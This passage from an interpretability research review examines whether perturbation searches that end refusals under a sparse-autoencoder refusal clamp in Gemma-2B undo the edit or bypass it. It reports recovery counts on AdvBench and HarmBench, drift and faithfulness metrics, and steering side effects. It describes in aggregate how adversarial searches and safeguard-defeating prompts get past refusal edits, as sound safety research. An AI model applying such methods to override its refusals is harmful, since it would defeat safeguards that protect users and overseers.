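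The null space also differs in size. A few clamped features leave a huge one, whereas thousands of sampled states may leave none. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which applies the method to unlearning, notes that the eigenvalues may all be nonzero, so a researcher has to choose a cutoff below which directions count as null. It also points out that the projection can block the intended change, because no projected update can affect knowledge that lies entirely outside the permitted directions.

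Results from AlphaEdit suggest that a null-space guarantee holds only partly in practice. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the specificity score, which tests predictions about related but unedited facts, had fallen from 89 to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier method without the projection. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits, but at 5,000 the success rate of the edits fell below 50 per cent in all four models they tested. The method also failed on Gemma 2 2B, possibly because that model rescales the edited layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the weight change no longer has the linear effect the method assumes.

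AlphaSteer has a similar weakness. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested it on harmless prompts that resemble a harmful one in wording or structure. Under AlphaSteer, the share of these prompts that Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse fell from 97.1 to 73.8 per cent, and in three other models it fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam, dropped by 2.5 to 10.3 points across the four models. The projection protects the states its designers sampled much better than it protects nearby ones, just as the feature-map Jacobian protects only the features on its list.

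### Recovering answers under a refusal clamp

In the refusal experiment, Cui and colleagues reversed the usual edit by raising refusal-related features at several layers of Gemma-2B to 3.0, so that the model refused requests it would otherwise answer. The suppressed behaviour is therefore answering, and recovery means that the model stops refusing, which is a weaker result than getting the original answer back. Because the clamped features are active, most should have nonzero gradients, so the vanishing rows are less of a problem here.

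The clamped model refused 203 of 520 prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Only 24 of these refusals were valid flips, because on the other 179 prompts the unedited model also refused or opened with a safety warning. On HarmBench-Test, a second set, there were 43 valid flips among 159 prompts.

| Prompts | Recovered | 95% interval | Relative drift | Downward drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
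| AdvBench | 23 of 24 | 79.8–99.3% | 0.131 | 0.127 |
| HarmBench-Test | 43 of 43 | 91.8–100% | 0.108 | 0.102 |

Relative drift is the distance the features moved from their readings just after the clamp, divided by the size of those readings. A search over soft suffixes, which are trained vectors attached to the end of the prompt, also stopped the refusals but caused much larger drift. So did an unconstrained search in the residual stream, though it is less clear how much larger its drift was. The unconstrained search is the more useful comparison because it acts on the same states as the projected search.

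The small samples leave the recovery rates uncertain. The AdvBench result is compatible with a true rate of 80 per cent, and the two intervals overlap, so the results are not evidence that recovery is easier on HarmBench-Test. Both intervals, like the one for the biology exam, assume that the cases are independent. Both results also come from one model and one set of features. Cui's team tried a second set, but it produced only two valid flips, and in both the unedited model's answer was garbled. These limits matter little for the bottleneck claim, because a single genuine bypass would refute it.

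For that claim, the drift is more important than the recovery rate. Downward drift counts only features that fell below their clamped readings, the direction that undoes this edit. If the features had drifted up and down equally, the AdvBench figure would be about 0.09. It was 0.127, nearly as large as the total drift, so almost all the remaining movement was towards reversal.

A 13 per cent fall would take a feature from 3.0 to about 2.6. Most of the edit would remain, but the small reduction might be enough to end a refusal that the edit had barely produced. Researchers could test this without a search by clamping the features at 2.6 and checking whether the model still refuses the same prompts.

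The average also hides differences between prompts. The 95 per cent interval for mean drift on AdvBench is 0.065 to 0.223, which for 24 cases implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. Drift can't be negative, so a few recoveries probably moved the features a lot while most barely moved them. The recoveries with little drift are the best candidates for a bypass, and a count of them would be more informative than the mean.

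### Clamping more features

To check whether the edit had clamped too few features, Cui and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 61, again using AdvBench prompts and a clamp value of 3.0. This sweep used layer 11 features and the encoder projection, so it does not test the Jacobian method.

| Features clamped | Recovered valid flips | Relative drift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 of 17 | 0.266 |
| 10 | 36 of 36 | 0.237 |
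| 15 | 45 of 45 | 0.403 |
| 20 | 42 of 45 | 0.410 |
| 30 | 58 of 59 | 0.436 |
| 40 | 61 of 62 | 0.479 |
| 50 | 64 of 64 | 0.409 |
| 61 | 64 of 64 | 0.383 |

Recovery stayed above 90 per cent throughout. The samples are too small to show a trend, since 16 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate from 73 to 99 per cent. Each row also has its own set of valid flips.

With 30 or more features, Cui's team used a looser test that also counted garbled output as suppression. Recoveries in this range are harder to interpret because the clamp may have damaged the model rather than made it refuse.

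The high recovery rates are unsurprising because even 61 encoder directions span at most 3 per cent of a 2,048-dimensional state. Clamping enough features to seriously restrict the search would probably ruin the model.

The drift, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.48, is harder to explain, because an encoder projection should hold the clamped features' readings fixed at the layer where the search acts. The search may have added its perturbation before layer 11, in which case the layer-11 encoder directions were the wrong ones to avoid. Or the measurement may have included tokens that the model wrote after the perturbed positions. An answer and a refusal contain different words, so they would produce different feature readings even if the search had left the clamped features alone. If the Jacobian runs measured drift the same way, part of their drift may also come from the change in wording.

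## Replaying parts of a recovery to see what carries it

Drift measurements show how far the clamped features moved, but not whether that movement ended the refusals. Cui and colleagues split each perturbation from the AdvBench refusal test into parts and added each part back alone, with the clamp still active. The part that ended the refusals was almost always the remainder, which the SAE could not describe. They conclude that the remainder contains enough information to bring the behaviour back. A less interesting explanation is that most vectors added to a model's state would fall largely into the remainder, whether or not they restored anything.

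### The split and the counts

The SAE encodes the clamped state before and after the search adds its perturbation $\delta$. Feature $i$ changes by $\Delta f_i = f_i(x_{\text{edited}} + \delta) - f_i(x_{\text{edited}})$, and the perturbation splits exactly into three parts:

$$\delta = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} \Delta f_i\, d_i}_{\text{clamped features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \notin S} \Delta f_i\, d_i}_{\text{other features}} + \underbrace{\delta_{\text{rem}}}_{\text{SAE remainder}}$$

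The last part is what remains after we subtract the first two. It equals the change in the SAE remainder, because the decoder's bias cancels when we subtract one reconstruction from the other.

| What the replay adds to the clamped state | Refusals ended |
|---|---|
| Full perturbation | 23 of 24 |
| SAE remainder only | 23 of 24 |
| Other features only | 2 of 24 |
| Most-changed other features only | 1 of 24 |
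| Clamped features only | 0 of 24 |
| Full perturbation without the most-changed other features | 21 of 24 |

Under a stricter count that also requires the answer to resemble the unedited model's, the full perturbation succeeded 15 times and the remainder 14 times.

Adding back only the change in the clamped features ended none of the refusals (the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 13.8 per cent). This is partial evidence that the 13 per cent fall in those features was not enough to end the refusals. But the formula splits the perturbation only at the layer where the search adds it, while the clamp covers several layers. The remainder could still lower refusal features in later layers, and the published counts do not include the drift that each part caused. If the remainder alone produced most of the later drift, its success could still be a reversal.

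The parts may also differ greatly in length. Cui and colleagues don't report the lengths, and they warn against treating them as shares of the whole because decoder directions overlap. Length matters because a vector can fail to restore an answer just because it is short. In their budget test on exam questions, no perturbation of length 2 restored an answer.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) shows that comparing vectors of different lengths can be misleading. It splits a steering vector into two parts and applies each to the same attention heads. The full vector raised a benchmark score by 8.4 points, one part alone by 7.4 and the other by 1.7. When the weaker part was rescaled to the length of the stronger one, it steered about as well but did more damage to the model's other abilities. The "other features" part of a recovery might also do better if rescaled.

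### Why an added vector tends to fall into the remainder

Suppose 64 features are active in a 2,048-dimensional state, and a perturbation doesn't change which features are active. The SAE's reconstruction can then change only within the span of 64 decoder directions, and any part of the perturbation outside that span goes into the remainder. For a perturbation in a random direction, that part accounts for about 97 per cent of the squared length on average ($1 - 64/2{,}048$). The projection makes the imbalance worse because it prevents the search from moving the clamped features.

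Even a perturbation along a known feature can count as remainder. For example, a feature might have the same unit vector as its encoder and decoder directions, a pre-activation of 0 and a threshold of 2. Adding 1.9 along that vector leaves the feature's reading at zero, so the formula assigns the entire perturbation to the remainder. A later layer with no such threshold could still respond to it. The formula also assigns a perturbation to the remainder when it pushes an inactive feature's pre-activation further below zero, because SAE features cannot have negative strengths.

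Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found both problems in vectors that came from ordinary prompts, without an adversarial search. When they encoded a steering vector directly, they got almost the same active features as for a vector of zeros, because the encoder's bias outweighed the vector. They also found that 51.2 per cent of the relevant features were more active on the prompts the vector steers away from, so an accurate description would need negative strengths. They suggest encoding two full states and subtracting the results, as the replay test does. This avoids the bias problem and can show decreases in active features, but it still misses changes below the threshold.

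Unusual states can affect which SAE features are active as well as the remainder. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typos to the input of a small model trained on text without any. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 per cent more SAE features became active. Unusual inputs often raised the reconstruction error too. A strange perturbation might therefore activate many irrelevant features as well as enlarge the remainder. This may not hold for SAEs that cap the number of active features, since these had no cap. It also may not hold for a vector that a search adds directly, since a typo passes through the model's earlier layers before it reaches the SAE.

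In SAEs with such a cap, the split is unstable. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines five pairs of such SAEs on neighbouring layers. Zeroing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. A small movement can therefore change whether the formula counts a component as a feature or as remainder.

An SAE's features can also respond only weakly to a meaningful change. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far the features move when a sentence changes slightly, for example from "3 doses" to "8 doses". Some of these changes produced very weak responses. Training the SAE to respond more evenly strengthened the weakest responses with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. This supports Cui's team in one respect, since an SAE can miss information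 that matters. It also means that when a perturbation doesn't show up in the features, we can infer little about whether the model uses an unusual route.

### Controls for the replay test

The clamp result gives a reason to doubt that the missing behaviour was in the remainder. A clamp leaves the original remainder in place, so at the first clamped layer the model still had everything in its state that the SAE had failed to describe, and it refused anyway. The search restored the answer by writing new material into the remainder. The replay shows that the remainder can control refusal, but not that the unedited model keeps its ability to answer there.

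A basic control would split perturbations that do not restore anything. They should have the same length as the successful ones, act at the same layer and token positions, and satisfy the same projection constraint. Researchers could use random vectors, or stop the search before the refusal ends and rescale the result. If 95 per cent of an unsuccessful perturbation also fell into the remainder, a similar share for a successful one would need no special explanation. A much lower share for the unsuccessful perturbations would suggest that recovery favours the remainder.

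The choice of random vectors matters. An early study, described in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), found that SAE reconstruction errors harmed a model more than random perturbations of the same length. The gap disappeared when later researchers instead perturbed the state along the difference between two real states. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) refines this baseline by using two states unrelated to the one under test. If the model represents concepts as directions, the difference between those states should be a mixture of real features. It would then be a harder comparison for the replay test than pure noise, which an SAE would not be expected to describe well.

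Two further controls would test the replay. Rescaling the "other features" part to the length of the remainder part would show whether it failed only because it was short. Researchers could also split a steering vector that already works, such as a refusal direction computed from ordinary prompts, and replay its parts. If the remainder also produced most of that vector's effect, success through the remainder would be common among added vectors and not specific to recovery. Joad and colleagues closely reconstructed refusal directions from a few SAE features, which suggests that the remainder might not produce most of the effect. But the recovery search could not use the clamped refusal features, so we expect the recovery to rely on the remainder more than an ordinary steering vector does.

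Cui and colleagues report none of these controls. From their counts, we can rule out a small set of alternative features as the main carrier of the recovery, but we can't tell whether the remainder contains hidden behaviour or only reflects what usually happens to an added vector.

### What SAE reconstruction error contains

The remainder of an ordinary state is more than noise. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, Engels and colleagues could predict roughly half of it from the full state with a linear map, though the share varied from 15 to 72 per cent between SAEs. This predictable part seems to include ordinary features that the dictionary has not learned. The rest stayed about the same size in middle layers as dictionaries grew, and a new SAE trained on it learned features that were less interpretable.

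Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, which is some evidence that the remainder is not an especially powerful channel. If the same holds for searched perturbations, $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ may restore the answer only because it makes up most of $\delta$.

Later studies also find ordinary features missing from SAE dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) moves features between dictionaries of different sizes and finds that larger ones contain some new features as well as finer versions of old ones. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller remainder with less linear structure, so an SAE can learn some of what Gemma Scope misses.

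A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well on reconstruction and still miss a lot. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a few extreme values can put nearly all of a state's variance along one direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

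However, we can't assume that a concept missing from the dictionary is in the remainder. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) looked for features of GPT-2 Small that had no counterpart in the next layer's dictionary. If the next SAE had merely missed these features, they should have appeared in its remainder. The team found no evidence that they did, and suggests that the features had split or merged instead.

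One could examine a recovery's remainder, $\delta_{\text{rem}}$, by training a second SAE on the remainders of ordinary states. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a suitable procedure, in which each new SAE is trained on what the previous ones left over. If the second SAE described $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ with a few recognisable features, that would greatly strengthen the claim that the first SAE had missed something meaningful. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the second SAE would also have only a limited number of active features on each token.

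### Checking the recovery with a second dictionary

Researchers could also train a second SAE on the same states, using a different random seed. In the capital-city example, they would find its California feature and measure that feature's activation in the unedited, clamped and recovered states. If the activation fell under the clamp and rose again during recovery while the first SAE's California feature stayed at zero, the search probably switched the concept back on in a form that the first SAE could not detect. That would favour indirect reversal over a bypass. In the refusal test the direction is the opposite, so researchers would check whether the second SAE's refusal features fell back towards their levels before the clamp.

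This check needs evidence that the two features really correspond. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features by the similarity of their decoder directions, then ablated each feature and its match separately. If $e$ is the change in the network's output from the first ablation and $e'$ the change from the second, the pair passes when

$$\frac{\sum \|e' - e\|^2}{\sum \|e\|^2} \le 0.25$$

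where the sums run over a set of images. The experiments used two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions, so a pass is good evidence of a shared effect. Similar directions are not enough. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7.

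Features with a shared effect can still have different encoder directions, and the recovery search could exploit this. Li also tested a rule that predicts a pass from the two cosines alone, and it was wrong for at most 3.4 per cent of pairs. The rule allows encoder directions to be up to 45 degrees apart. At that angle, if the encoder directions have unit length, a perturbation of length 1 can raise the second feature's pre-activation by about 0.7 without changing the first's. An encoder projection based on one SAE therefore only partly protects against reactivating the same concept's feature in another SAE.

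Many features in language models may have no usable match in another training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that only 30 per cent of features recurred across seeds in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B. The features with the largest ablation effects can be even less stable: in GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found no match for 47 of the top 50. Several of these features jointly rebuild the one dominant direction, and their other components cancel. Zeroing one feature causes damage mostly by upsetting this cancellation. If a clamp worked this way, it would be another disruption that a search could cancel.

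Neither Li nor Cui's team read a recovered state with a second SAE, so we don't know whether the refusal recoveries reversed the edit in a way the first SAE missed. If the matched features returned to their old readings, that would be strong evidence of a reversal. If they stayed at their clamped readings, the evidence for a bypass would be weaker, because the perturbation might fall into the second SAE's remainder too. Agreement across several seeds would help, provided the matched features had first passed an ablation test like Li's in the language model itself.

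## Measuring whether the recovered behaviour is the original one

Reading the edited features after a recovery, with one SAE or several, shows whether the edit is still in force, but not whether the model behaves as it did before the edit. To test that, we have to compare the recovered output with the unedited model's output. Words such as "faithfulness" and "fidelity" can refer to either check, and a recovery can pass one and fail the other. For example, a search might produce nonsense while every edited feature keeps its edited value, or it might restore the original answer word for word by undoing the edit.

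### Measuring how far the edited features moved

Let $c$ be the values that a clamp is meant to set, $z_{\text{clamp}}$ the features' readings just after the clamp, and $z_{\text{rec}}$ their readings after the recovery. Cui and colleagues define

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{activation drift} &= \|z_{\text{rec}} - c\| \\
\text{relative drift} &= \|z_{\text{rec}} - z_{\text{clamp}}\| \,/\, \|z_{\text{clamp}}\| \\
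\text{clamp-floor violation} &= \|[z_{\text{clamp}} - z_{\text{rec}}]_+\| \,/\, \|z_{\text{clamp}}\| \\
\text{relative perturbation size} &= \|\delta\| \,/\, \|x_{\text{edited}}\|
\end{aligned}$$

The subscript $+$ replaces negative entries with zero. Clamp-floor violation is the "downward drift" in the refusal results above. A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. Recovery with zero reactivation is a yes-or-no measure, also used in the probe results above.

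Suppose an edit raises four refusal features from 0 to 3, and the SAE then measures exactly 3 for each. The vector of these four measurements has length 6.

| What the search does | Readings | Activation drift | Relative drift | Clamp-floor violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns one feature off | (3, 3, 3, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halves all four | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubles one feature | (3, 3, 3, 6) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

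Relative drift is the same in every row, although doubling a feature strengthens the edit and turning one off completely undoes part of it. Clamp-floor violation separates the harmless case from the other two but doesn't distinguish one complete reversal from four partial ones. The largest fall in any single feature would, since it is 3 for the complete reversal and 1.5 for the partial ones. If the SAE had read 2.8 for each feature after the clamp, activation drift would have been 0.4 before the search started, while relative drift would have been zero. Relative perturbation size doesn't depend on the readings, so a perturbation of length 40 in a state of length 800 scores 0.05 in all three rows.

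Relative drift doesn't work for a clamp at zero, because its denominator is nearly zero. Researchers can average the readings instead, but an average can hide a reversal. Suppose a clamp holds 20 features at zero, and the California feature returns to its old reading of 5 while the other 19 stay at zero. The mean reading is only 0.25. It would be the same if all 20 features rose to 0.25, though none of them would be properly back on. The zero-reactivation test catches the California feature because it uses the highest reading. In the unconstrained probe runs, mean reactivation was also low, but few recoveries passed this test.

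Relative drift also hides reversals when the clamp is large. If $n$ features have equal readings and one drops to zero, relative drift is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.13 for 61 features. Including many token positions lowers it further. In the AdvBench runs, Cui's team had not saved the length of the internal state, so it divided the perturbation's length by the length of the clamped features' readings, which gave 0.153. The HarmBench-Test figure of 0.049 uses the state's length, so the two are not comparable. The AdvBench perturbations had length 40, which implies that the readings' combined length was roughly 260. If most readings were near 3, there were thousands of them, probably because the measure covers many token positions. Turning off one feature at one position would then produce a relative drift of about 0.01, even if the model's choice between answering and refusing depended on that position.

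### How many recovered answers resemble the original

Cui's main refusal measure checks only whether a response opens with a refusal or a safety warning. The team also counted responses that stayed close to the unedited model's answer, using a looser and a stricter criterion. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

| Prompts | No longer refused | Resembled the original | Resembled it under the strict criterion |
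|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 (42.7–78.8%) | 12 of 24 (31.4–68.6%) |
| HarmBench-Test | 43 of 43 | 19 of 43 (30.4–58.9%) | 14 of 43 (20.5–47.5%) |

Across both sets, the search ended 66 of 67 refusals, but only 34 of the responses resembled the original and 26 met the strict criterion. These counts are low, given that the search's loss directly rewarded resemblance to the unedited model's response.

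It is hard to say how low, because the counts have no baseline. Two answers sampled from the unedited model for the same prompt may also fail to resemble each other. Cui and colleagues give no numerical threshold for resemblance, and in the one example they describe, the match was based on the heading, framing and format. A response could meet that standard and still have different content.

A response that doesn't refuse may also be broken. The detector looks for phrases such as "I cannot", so it doesn't flag a string of repeated punctuation. Cui's team therefore automatically sorted the responses by their openings. On AdvBench, 19 of the 24 recovered responses opened like real answers, 4 were partial refusals, and 1 was a full refusal or garbled. On HarmBench-Test, where the main measure counted 43 successes, 4 responses were garbled or repetitive and 2 were partial refusals or opened with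 a safety warning. Manual labels were still pending, so nobody had confirmed that the remaining responses were coherent. One of the unedited model's AdvBench responses also fell into the "full refusal or garbled" category. It was probably garbled, since the filter had already excluded refusals, and a recovery that resembled it would not be a success.

The gap between the two measures widens as the clamp covers more features. In the earlier sweep, the search still ended nearly every refusal, but the share of responses resembling the original fell from 15 of 17 at 5 features to 31 of 45 at 20, 28 of 59 at 30, and 8 of 64 at 61. Cui and colleagues attribute the fall to damage from the wider clamps rather than to a loss of recovery routes. That is plausible, but it would mean that at most 8 of the 64 ended refusals at the widest setting are evidence that the original behaviour survived.

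### Circuit faithfulness

Circuit research has a longer history of measuring how closely one computation reproduces another. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers believe performs a task. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when they ablate everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

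$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a behavioural score, such as the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3, the fully ablated model −1 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit that scores 5 has a faithfulness of 1.5, which means it overshoots the full model.

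The faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested a well-known name-completion circuit in GPT-2 that had originally scored 87 per cent. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score, in one setting to a median well above 100 per cent. Replacing activations with those from another input, rather than with an average over many inputs, lowered it. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

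Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the result. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 2 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average score by the full model's gives 56 per cent, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts (50 and 300) gives 175 per cent.

Some findings depend less on the choice of ablation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), three kinds of ablation had the same effect on a set of attention heads. But agreement between simple ablations doesn't guarantee that a circuit would pass a harder test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits did much worse on just one condition of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

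The granularity of the test also matters. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also found that circuits with different connections could carry out the same computation, so a recovery that uses different connections from the original run is not necessarily a bypass.

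### What benchmarks now measure

Mueller's team noticed that researchers used faithfulness for two purposes, finding parts that help the model do a task and finding parts that reproduce its behaviour, mistakes included. MIB has a score for each. Both use circuits $C_k$ that contain a growing share $k$ of the network's connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

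Higher values of the circuit performance ratio (CPR) are better, and a circuit can raise its CPR by overshooting the full model's performance. Circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at zero and penalises deviations in either direction. MIB standardises the ablation by taking replacement activations from a predetermined, matched input, and it includes random circuits as a control. The random circuits had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, while one of the best methods scored between 0.00 and 0.22.

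Very different circuits can score well on CPR and CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which one method achieved a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on name completion in GPT-2. The two scores must come from different circuits, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 would give a CMD of at least 1.43. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD also penalises a method for correctly finding components that hurt performance, because the method will include them early, which lowers faithfulness.

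Researchers still use these measures in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a refusal or sycophancy circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 per cent of the difference between two runs. It does not cap values above 100 per cent, so overshoot remains visible.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of summary score can reverse a ranking of circuits. It compares circuits that reproduced a behaviour from the smallest sizes with circuits that did nothing until they contained about 1 per cent of the components and then overshot. Both MIB scores favoured the circuits that started late, but a score that gives more weight to small circuits favoured the early ones, by 0.76 to 0.59.

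They also add a measure of necessity called "kill", the share of performance lost when researchers patch the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. A circuit can have perfect faithfulness and a low kill score if backup components take over. A further measure, "net", subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the kill score. On the model Qwen3-1.7B, one method matched the best kill scores on four of five tasks but had a negative net score on three, meaning that patching its circuits harmed other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

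### A graded score for recoveries

Recovery tests could borrow the faithfulness formula, with the edited model in place of the fully ablated one:

$$r = \frac{m(\text{recovered}) - m(\text{edited})}{m(\text{unedited}) - m(\text{edited})}$$

Suppose the unedited model prefers "Sacramento" to "Albany" by 4 points, and the clamp changes this to −2. A search that brings the preference to 1 gives $r = 0.5$, and one that brings it to 10 gives $r = 2$. A yes-or-no count treats both as full recoveries. The overshoot is a warning sign because a vector that restored the original computation should bring the score back to about 4, whereas one that only promotes the word "Sacramento" could push it well past that. Cui's count of 37 recoveries out of 37 on name completion shows that the preference changed sign each time, but not where it ended up.

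As with CMD, researchers should average $|1 - r|$ instead of $r$, so that recoveries at 0.5 and 1.5 don't cancel. When valid flips are defined by the sign of the score, the denominator is always positive but can be tiny, so researchers should also report the spread across prompts. For long answers, $m$ could be the average log-probability the model assigns to the unedited model's answer.

The score also needs reference points. Resampling the unedited model would show how much its answers vary without any edit, and whole-state patching could provide another reference point.

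### Side effects on other behaviours

If a search has really restored the model's original behaviour, it shouldn't have changed much else. A recovery adds a vector to the model's state, as steering does, and research on steering gives reason to check for other changes. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) found that such interventions often made the text less coherent and did worse than simple prompting. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered models on bias, harmful generation and hallucination, then measured changes in behaviours that were not targeted, such as sycophancy and moral judgement. Some combinations of method, model and target had severe side effects.

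Stronger steering generally makes side effects worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures and found that no activation-steering method had a stronger effect than the main prompting baseline without more side effects. Recoveries at their maximum permitted size, which seem to include nearly all the refusal recoveries, therefore deserve particular suspicion.

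*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected others in a list of 67. In three models, between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs tested showed a significant effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. Researchers therefore can't rule out side effects by checking that a recovery vector is nearly orthogonal to other known directions.

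Checks on ordinary prompts can miss the damage. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, safety scores on plainly harmful requests changed by −0.10 to +0.01, depending on the method. When the same requests came with text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the scores fell by 0.19 to 0.30. None of the 12 earlier works they surveyed had included this test. Averages can also mislead. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes in fine-tuned models mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, which aggregate scores concealed.

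Side effects could also help identify the kind of recovery. Suppose a refusal clamp also shortens all the model's answers. A search that undoes the clamp should restore the original length along with the answer, while a bypass specific to answering should leave the answers short. The test compares the unedited, clamped and recovered models on a side effect that the search's loss doesn't reward reversing. Cui's loss rewards resemblance to the original response, so length would be a poor choice there. Injection could also leave the clamp's side effects in place, so their persistence would be evidence against a reversal but wouldn't establish a bypass.

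## Comparing an intervention with what the unedited network does

A recovery can match the original answer, leave no side effects, and still produce the answer through a pathway that the unedited model never uses. Researchers have debated this possibility since 2023, mostly in connection with activation patching. A patch that changes the output as expected may act on something the network uses, or it may activate a pathway that normally does nothing.

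### An inert direction joined to a dormant one

The dispute is about patches that replace only part of a state. Let $h_b$ be the state in a base run and $h_s$ the state in a source run. For a unit direction $v$, the patch gives the base state the source run's component along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + \bigl(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\bigr)\, v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by gradient descent. It tries the patch on many pairs of inputs and adjusts $v$ until the output changes as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

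Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along such a direction can succeed for the wrong reason. The patch works only if the two runs differ along $v$ and later layers respond to a change along $v$, but these two properties can come from different directions. The runs may differ along an inert direction, which no later layer uses. A change along a dormant direction would affect the output, but its value is the same in both runs. If $v$ is the sum of the two directions, rescaled to length 1, the difference along the inert direction determines how far the patch moves the state, and part of that movement is along the dormant direction, which affects the output.

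Their toy network turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs the third value plus twice the second, which is $x$ again. The first value is inert, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. The table shows patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
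| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ produces the right output without changing the third value. It does so by setting the second value, which is zero on every real input, to 2.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task, where the model must track which of two names the sentence repeats. Earlier research had traced this signal to attention heads and found no significant contribution from the layer-8 MLP, a feed-forward block that expands the state into 3,072 hidden values and projects them back down to 768. That projection ignores at least 2,304 dimensions, so the hidden layer has many inert directions. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on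 average.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

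The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its null-space part, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, which makes sense because no earlier signal at the final token can bypass a patch to the residual stream.

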